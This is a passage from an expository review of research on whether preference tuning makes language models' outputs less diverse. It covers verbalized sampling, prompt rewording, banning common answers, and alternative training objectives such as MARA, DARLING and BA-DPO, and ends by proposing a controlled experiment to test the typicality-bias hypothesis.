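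There is better evidence that training a model to imitate another can narrow its output. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on answers from a larger teacher. On news summarisation, a judging model preferred the resulting Llama 3.1 8B model's summaries to the human reference 83% of the time, compared with 55% after SFT on the human summaries. They also report that training on the teacher's answers caused mode collapse. However, a single teacher has a narrower style than a large group of human writers even if it has never been preference-tuned, so preference tuning may not be the cause. The large loss of diversity in Olmo 3 Think is similarly ambiguous, because its data came from only two teachers.

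A test would need to vary only the teacher's preference tuning. Researchers could take a model family with public checkpoints, such as Tulu 3, and have its SFT and DPO versions answer the same prompts. They would match the two sets of answers for length and quality, then train a separate copy of one base model on each set. If the hypothesis is right, the copy trained on the DPO version's answers should give less varied answers than the other. A third copy trained on human-written answers would show how much SFT narrows a model when the training answers don't come from another model.

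Even a clear difference between the students would show only that narrowness from DPO passes from teacher to student. Linking that narrowness to annotators' preference for typical responses would require another teacher, trained on preference pairs selected so that the preferred response is the more typical one exactly half the time. If that teacher and its student were just as narrow, the loss at both stages would have to come from something in preference tuning other than typicality bias.

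## What happens when the prompt, the objective or the data is changed

Users can try to recover lost variety by changing the prompt, and developers can also change the training objective or the preference data. Each remedy gives some evidence about the cause. If a new prompt brings back variety, tuning cannot have erased the model's ability to produce it. If a new objective preserves variety with the same annotator judgements, those judgements do not make the loss unavoidable. To show that a taste for typical text causes the loss, however, researchers would have to remove that taste from the data and change nothing else.

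### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the typicality hypothesis, also proposed a remedy called verbalized sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The full prompt tells the model to sample at random from the whole distribution or only from its tails, for example responses with a probability below 10%. The user can keep all five answers or have a program pick one according to the stated probabilities. The method needs no training and no access to the model's internal probabilities.

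The main tests covered poems, stories and jokes. Each method produced 30 responses to every writing prompt, with direct prompting using 30 separate requests and verbalized sampling using six requests for five responses each. The average embedding distance between responses was 1.6 to 2.1 times as large with verbalized sampling as with direct prompting. The increase was 1.5 to 2 times as large for larger models as for smaller ones. Quality, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stayed about the same on average but fell for some models. For example, the score for GPT-4.1's poems fell from 68.6 to 63.7, and the score for Llama 3.1 70B's jokes fell from 84.3 to 76.4.

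The result for Tulu 3 is the most informative about preference tuning. After DPO, the model's poems kept about 67% of the base model's diversity with verbalized sampling, compared with 24% when the prompt asked for a single poem. The diversity score for verbalized sampling stayed at around 30% through the later stages of training, while the score for direct prompting nearly halved at DPO. DPO therefore hardly changed the range of poems the model could produce when asked for several, even though it greatly changed what the model wrote when asked for one. Dierking and colleagues similarly found that models could still argue for a view they almost never chose by default.

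### What the proof establishes

Zhang and colleagues argue that the method works because different prompts collapse to different modes. Suppose tuning has left a model with one fixed reply to each prompt. If the prompt asks for a coffee joke, the model always gives the most typical one. If it asks for five, the model always gives the same list, and a program that picks from the list at random returns each joke 20% of the time. If the prompt also asks for the probability of each joke, the program can pick using those probabilities, and the result can be any distribution over the five jokes, including the base model's.

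In the last step of the proof, Zhang and colleagues assume that the list contains every possible response and that the stated probabilities equal the base model's. They acknowledge in a remark that this amounts to choosing how good the model is, and they show that if each stated probability is off by a small amount, the resulting distribution is off by no more than that amount. The proof therefore shows that a reply in this format could reproduce the base distribution, but experiments are needed to find out whether real models give such replies.

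In one experiment, Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for a distribution over the 50 US states. Its stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to the frequencies of the states' names in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text (a KL divergence of 0.12). But a model can learn that people write about California more often than Wyoming, as it learns other facts, and report this without recovering its base model's distribution. Jokes and stories have no comparable reference list, so we can infer little about them from the match for states.

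Models often describe a distribution better than they sample from it. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for one air travel destination at a temperature of 0.2 all returned Chicago O'Hare. A single request for a distribution at the same temperature gave about 35 destinations with an entropy of 3.97 bits, which is as varied as 16 equally likely ones. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested several prompts meant to close this gap. One described the model's behaviour so far, for instance that it had produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. Another gave it 20 examples in the right proportions, and a third set out an arithmetic procedure for drawing at random.

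*BehaviorBench* (2026) compared models' response distributions with those of people, which matters because a varied distribution can still be wrong. On nine tasks with data on human responses, the distributions that general-purpose models verbalized, or stated when asked, tended to be closer to the human ones than the distributions from repeated sampling. Models built specifically to simulate human behaviour showed the opposite pattern. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second with repeated sampling and last when asked to state the distribution. Verbalizing therefore seems to help models whose sampling has become narrow, but it is not a generally better way to recover what a model has learned.

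### How much a plain list achieves

In the theory, the stated probabilities matter because a list without them can produce only a uniform distribution over its items. Zhang and colleagues also tested plain lists, so we can check how much the probabilities add. Thirty people per task rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The last two columns show the share of verbalized sampling's improvement over direct prompting that the plain list achieved. The embedding column is calculated from the published scores of nine or ten models.

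| Task | Direct | Plain list | Verbalized | List's share of the gain, human ratings | List's share, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 93% | 85% |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 | 35% | 66% |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 | 6% | 59% |

For jokes, the standard example of mode collapse, asking for a list without probabilities produces nearly all of the gain. For stories, human raters saw almost no benefit from the list, though the benefit measured with embeddings was substantial. Asking for probabilities may therefore help with longer writing. But the human ratings cover only 30 pairs per method for each task, all from one model, so the 0.3-point advantage for stories is not very reliable.

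Asking for a list can produce more variety because the model writes each joke with the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them. Suppose a model tells the mugging joke 90% of the time and five other jokes 2% of the time each. Five separate requests will return five mugging jokes 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A single request for five different jokes will always return five different jokes if the model follows the instruction. The underlying probabilities are the same in both cases, and the list works whether they came from annotators, imitation data or a training algorithm.

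*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking for all the answers to questions that have many. The score was the percentage of valid answers that appeared among the first 50. With GPT-4o, the plain request covered 89.8% and the version with probabilities covered 84.3%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they covered 88.6% and 89.8%. Using the original verbalized sampling prompt as a system prompt raised Llama's coverage from 72.0% to 79.2% and made almost no difference for GPT-4o. The researchers left the method out of their main experiments because it did no better overall than asking for all the answers.

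Zhang and colleagues did find that verbalized sampling had a practical advantage over lists in another test. They used each method to write 1,000 competition mathematics questions, then trained small models on worked solutions to them. The models' average accuracy was 30.6% with direct prompting, 34.3% with a plain list and 36.1% with verbalized sampling. The method is useful, and asking for probabilities sometimes improves on a list alone, but neither result depends on why the model had become repetitive.

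### Rewording the prompt

Schaeffer and colleagues still asked for a single answer and changed only the wording of the prompt. They asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, using a plain prompt and five alternatives chosen in advance. In one alternative, they asked the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to consider what most language models would write and then choose something else.

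All five prompts raised diversity as measured by embeddings. With the poet prompt, the effective rank of one model's responses rose from 17.4 to 28.9 on average. Effective rank roughly counts the independent directions in which the embeddings vary, and is similar to the Vendi Score. Length does not explain the increase, because the most effective prompt produced the shortest responses.

The change in ideas was much smaller. The most common idea's share fell from 48% of classifiable responses to 34–35% with the two strongest prompts. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which chance could easily explain. The share of responses that the labelling model could not classify rose from 20% to 39–45%. Some of these may contain new ideas and others may be obscure. The researchers did not test whether quality changed.

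The result still weakens the case for training-level solutions made in an earlier version of *Artificial Hivemind*. That case rested on the failure of one sampling method, min-p. Rewording the prompt can make a dominant answer less common without any training, but it evidently does much less to widen the set of ideas the model chooses from.

### Banning the favourite

Another approach is to forbid the most common answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* tested this with the names language models give characters, such as Elara and Elias. The researchers generated 44,782 stories in four languages with 20 models and model variants, and compared eight ways of choosing names. Their main measure is the probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name. They split this probability between names that were already common in the model's ordinary output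 and names that were not.

With ordinary prompts, names that were already common contributed 7.0 percentage points. Banning each model's 20 most frequent names cut this to 0.2 points, but other names then contributed 1.4 points, the most under any method. Gemma 3 switched from Tiber to Hemlock, Ministral 3 from Elias to Veyra, and Qwen 3.6 from Elara to Zog. Llama 3.3, which seldom named its characters unprompted, named 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine under the ban.

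The study calls this displacement a balloon effect and states that the new names concentrate just as heavily, but its own figures show less concentration. After the ban, names coincided about three-quarters less often, and the top name's share of characters fell from 21–23% to 8%. The greater drawback was that the names became less plausible. The share that appear in civil registries fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help.

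Sharpening would produce some displacement, because banning the most likely response makes the next one the favourite. In the earlier example with γ = 2, typicality bias left the four coffee jokes with shares of 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. If a user bans the first joke and the others keep their relative proportions, the second joke's share rises to 64%. But Zog was probably not the next most likely name after Elara, so the ban must also have changed the context in which the model chose names, perhaps by suggesting that the user wanted unusual ones.

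The names that models favour fit poorly with the typicality hypothesis. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common generated names is among the five most popular in the civil registry. In French, Leo leads both lists, but it accounts for 16.6% of characters and only 0.7% of births. A base model might still assign Elara a high probability at the start of a fantasy story. The names could also come from imitation. The same study cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced a pattern of lighthouse stories about a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

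In the most successful method, the model writes a story with placeholders and then proposes five sets of names with probabilities, rather than relying on a fixed list. A program rejects any set containing a name given to at least 2% of characters in the model's ordinary output or in the current run. This cut coincidences by 95% but used 3.3 times the usual number of tokens. Three readers who did not know which method had produced each story showed no clear preference between these stories and ordinary ones. The placeholders and the list of candidates accounted for most of the improvement, together cutting coincidences by 89% before the program rejected any sets.

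### Changing the target of training

Developers can also change the distribution that training aims for. The four coffee jokes show how three algorithms do this differently. Suppose again that the jokes are equally good and that the reference model produces them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. The strength of typicality bias, α, and the penalty coefficient, β, are both 0.1, with α applied to the total log-probability.

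Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a reward for entropy, in a method they call preference-matching RLHF. The policy maximises the average of r(y) − log p(y), and the solution is

p(y) = exp(r(y)) / (sum of exp(r) over all responses)

The reference model and β no longer appear. If the reward model captures a 51% preference exactly, the policy gives the preferred response 51% of the time. Because nothing keeps the policy close to ordinary language, Xiao and colleagues use a version restricted to responses that resemble natural text. They measured how far the tuned models' probabilities diverged from the reward model's preferences. Compared with standard RLHF, the new method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, though the match was still far from exact.

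An algorithm that reproduces preferences faithfully will also reproduce any bias in them. If the reward contains the typicality term α × log p₀(y), the algorithm gives equally good answers probabilities proportional to p₀(y)^α. The bias remains, but a small β no longer magnifies it. In the example, the four jokes get 26%, 26%, 25% and 23%, which is more even than in the reference model.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, keep the reference model but split the KL penalty in two. One part favours responses that the reference model finds probable, and the other favours a spread of responses. Their soft preference learning keeps β as the weight of the first part and gives the second its own weight, here written λ (lambda). The solution becomes

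p(y) = p₀(y)^(β/λ) × exp(r(y) / λ) / Z

When λ equals β, the objective is that of standard RLHF. A larger λ acts like a higher temperature applied to complete responses. The most probable response stays the most probable, but by a smaller margin. With typicality bias in the reward, the exponent on p₀ for equally good answers is (α + β)/λ. Setting λ to 0.2 in the example makes the exponent 1 and restores the reference model's shares exactly. Raising λ also weakens the effect of real differences in quality, because λ divides the whole reward.

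To test the method, Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on human preferences and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. After DPO, the model often used the same name for the doctor, Amelia, and the same family relationship. Raising the temperature to 1.4 added variety but also produced many strings that were not words. Soft preference learning with λ at twice β added a similar amount of variety with much less damage to the text, but quality declined at higher values of λ. They suggest that noise in the preference data may be one reason, since raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in their dataset and favouring the majority removes some random errors.

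Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), from *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, keeps the KL penalty and changes the rewards instead. It takes a good answer that the reference model already finds probable as an anchor, then adjusts the rewards of other good answers until the ideal policy gives them all the same probability. By the formula for the ideal policy, a good answer y needs the reward

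r(anchor) + β × log(p₀(anchor) / p₀(y))

If the mugging joke is the anchor and another joke is a quarter as probable, the other joke's reward must be higher by 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. The paper reports that MARA increased diversity without reducing quality, both in language models doing checkable and open-ended tasks and in a model that designs molecules.

| Objective | Policy for equally good jokes | Shares of the four jokes |
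|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | p₀ squared | 53%, 30%, 13%, 3% |
| Soft preference learning, λ = 0.2 | p₀ | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% |
| Preference-matching RLHF | p₀ to the power 0.1 | 26%, 26%, 25%, 23% |
| MARA | the same for every joke | 25% each |

MARA can remove the effect of typicality bias on the choice among good answers, but not on which answers count as good. If a reward model scores an unusual joke too low to qualify, MARA does not make the language model more likely to tell it.

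All three methods use the same human judgements as standard training, so their success supports Xiao and colleagues' view that the objective itself causes some of the loss of diversity. Their success is not evidence against typicality bias, because each method would also counteract a sharpening that began with annotators. The tasks with checkable answers are more informative because a program decides whether the answers are correct. Any narrowing that MARA prevents during that training therefore cannot have come from annotators' tastes in the rewards.

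### Rewarding uncommon good answers

Developers can instead keep the usual objective and change which answers count as preferred. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) does this with a method called DivPO, which samples several answers to a prompt, scores them with a reward model and sorts them into good and bad. It marks the good answer that differs most from the rest as preferred and the bad answer that differs least as rejected. Ordinary DPO then trains the model on these pairs to favour rare good answers over common bad ones.

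*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds diversity into the reward for reinforcement learning. Its method, DARLING, uses a classifier to decide which of a model's answers to a prompt have the same meaning. It then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. If two of four programming jokes play on the two meanings of "bug", each of those keeps two-thirds of its score, while the other two, which differ from all the rest, keep their full scores. Because the scores are multiplied, an unusual answer with a quality score near zero still earns almost nothing.

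The team trained Llama models on 10,000 real user requests, using a single reward model to score quality. The win rates come from AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4o to compare each model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers and adjusts the score for length. The number of distinct answers comes from NoveltyBench.

| Model | Win rate | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before further training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
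| With GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| With DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| With DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B before further training | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| With GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| With DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Standard reinforcement learning with GRPO improved the smaller model's win rate but removed 61% of its distinct answers. DivPO kept most of them but improved quality less. DARLING scored highest on both measures. Before training, the 70-billion-parameter model recommended Amazon all four times it was asked where to shop for a leather wallet. After training, it recommended Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, with different reasons each time.

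The fall to 2.08 is also much larger than the small loss that *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* reported for Qwen3-1.7B with the same algorithm. The two experiments used different models and reward models, so training on chat requests can evidently reduce diversity very little or a great deal.

*Forty Shades of Blue*, a more recent paper, improves on DivPO by training a single model to play several numbered roles. It rewards each role for answering differently from the others, but only when the answer meets a quality standard set for each prompt. Starting from Qwen3-8B, the method averaged 0.482 on an embedding-based measure of diversity, compared with 0.274 for the strongest version of DivPO, and scored 7 percentage points higher on general ability. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, while the original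 model gave about 18. Leaving out the role number returns the model to its ordinary behaviour, which is useful for questions with one right answer.

DARLING and GRPO used the same reward model for quality, so any typicality bias in it was present in both. DARLING's direct reward for differences between answers was enough to offset whatever was narrowing them. Li and colleagues also applied DARLING to competition mathematics, where the quality reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It again beat GRPO, both on single attempts and on the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Because DARLING helped both with and without a reward based on human preferences, its success cannot show that those preferences caused the narrowing.

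*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* advises developers who value diversity to collect training answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from several models with different backgrounds instead of one or two. It concludes from the Olmo 3 checkpoints that the mix of data affects when diversity falls and how sharply, but not the level it eventually reaches. This is a reasonable reading, since the finished Think and Instruct models had similar diversity after quite different SFT data, but the evidence comes from only one model family.

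### Planting a bias and removing it

A stronger test of cause is to add a known bias and then try to remove it. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) did this in *BA-DPO*, using pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. They signed each response with a first name that signals a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators then voted on the pairs, based on both the difference in quality and a planted preference for certain names. This preference averaged about 1.0 on the Bradley-Terry scale, enough to make an annotator choose the favoured kind of signature 73% of the time when the two responses were equally good.

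Before training, the policy used both kinds of signature equally often. After ordinary DPO, it used the favoured kind with 96% probability. A moderate bias in annotators led to near-total dominance in the model, which is the full sequence that the typicality hypothesis proposes, though the attribute has nothing to do with quality.

Bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO) adds a term to the formula for each annotator's choice:

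P(annotator k prefers y₁) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂) + θₖ × (d(y₁) − d(y₂)))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), d(y) is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 otherwise, and θₖ is the annotator's bias towards it. Training estimates the biases together with the policy. A comparison has less influence on the policy when the bias favours the winning response, and more when it favours the losing one. The method removed 81% to 95% of the shift DPO caused, with no loss in judged quality. On MultiPref, a dataset with real annotators, it removed about half of DPO's tendency to lengthen responses.

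Ferrara and colleagues also proved that preference votes can be used to work out how annotators' biases differ from one another, but not the average level of those biases. If everyone favours an attribute equally, the data look the same whether the attribute makes responses better or everyone shares a bias towards it, so the researcher has to decide which to assume. By default, BA-DPO leaves the attribute as common as it was in the reference model.

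If all annotators prefer familiar phrasing, more votes will not show whether they are biased or whether familiar phrasing is clearer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* argues that a typicality bias, unlike errors from a small sample, would persist as the preference data grew. Training on larger and larger datasets could therefore rule out random errors as the cause of narrowing, but could not distinguish a preference for typical text from other shared preferences.

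BA-DPO corrects only attributes that the researcher specifies. When Ferrara and colleagues specified only one of the two signals in the signatures, the method removed only part of that signal and left the other in the policy. The experiments covered names, length and formatting, but not typicality. The method allows attributes that vary continuously, so a researcher could use a base model's log-probability as d(y). The bias term would then absorb every preference for typical text, including a justified preference for text with fewer mistakes, unless the compared responses were equally good.

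### The experiment that would identify the cause

Most of these remedies would work regardless of what had made the model repetitive. For example, *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some of a tuned model's layers to their pretrained values. This made answers to open-ended questions more varied in three model families while nearly all the answers remained correct, and it added to the benefit of verbalized sampling. The method uses no new preference data and would partly reverse a loss of variety whether SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning had caused it.

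The decisive experiment would be to train the same SFT model twice, once on preference data that contains the typicality bias and once on data with the bias removed. Both runs would use the same prompts, β and number of training steps. The average quality of the preferred responses would be the same in both datasets, and so would the average quality of the rejected responses.

Researchers could create the second dataset by discarding comparisons. Suppose the more typical response wins 590 of 1,000 comparisons between responses of similar quality. Discarding 180 of those 590 at random leaves 410 wins for each side. The researchers would also discard 180 of the first dataset's 1,000 comparisons at random, so that both datasets had 820. They would have to balance the wins separately for small and large differences in typicality, or the more typical response might still win more often when the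 difference was large. They would also match length and formatting, since a preference for either could otherwise replace the preference for typicality.

Holding quality constant also matters because, if balancing typicality lowered the quality of the preferred responses, the second model might stay more varied only because it had learned less. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) made controlled changes to UltraFeedback and found that the quality of the preferred responses was the main influence on a trained model's performance, mattering much more than the gap in quality between preferred and rejected responses. Researchers could check whether the second model had just learned less by comparing the two models at points in training where they had moved equally far from the SFT model and gained equally in quality.

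They would then measure the diversity of acceptable answers to requests that allow many, such as requests for names, jokes and story ideas. Suppose the effective number of ideas is ten for the SFT model and six after training on the biased data. If it is nine after training on the balanced data, typicality bias accounts for three of the four lost ideas. If it is six and a half, typicality bias accounts for very little of the loss. Repeating each training run several times would show how much the result varies by chance, and using both DPO and RLHF would show whether it depends on the algorithm.

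No published study appears to have varied the typicality of preferred responses and measured the effect on the trained model. Zhang and colleagues support their hypothesis with the HelpSteer regression, a mathematical derivation and tests of verbalized sampling on models that others had trained. Ferrara and colleagues come closest, because they controlled a bias and traced it into the policy, but the bias was towards signatures. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* controlled the quality of the preferred responses but did not vary their typicality. The experiment could be run with public materials, since Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 have open SFT checkpoints and any open base model can score the typicality of the responses.
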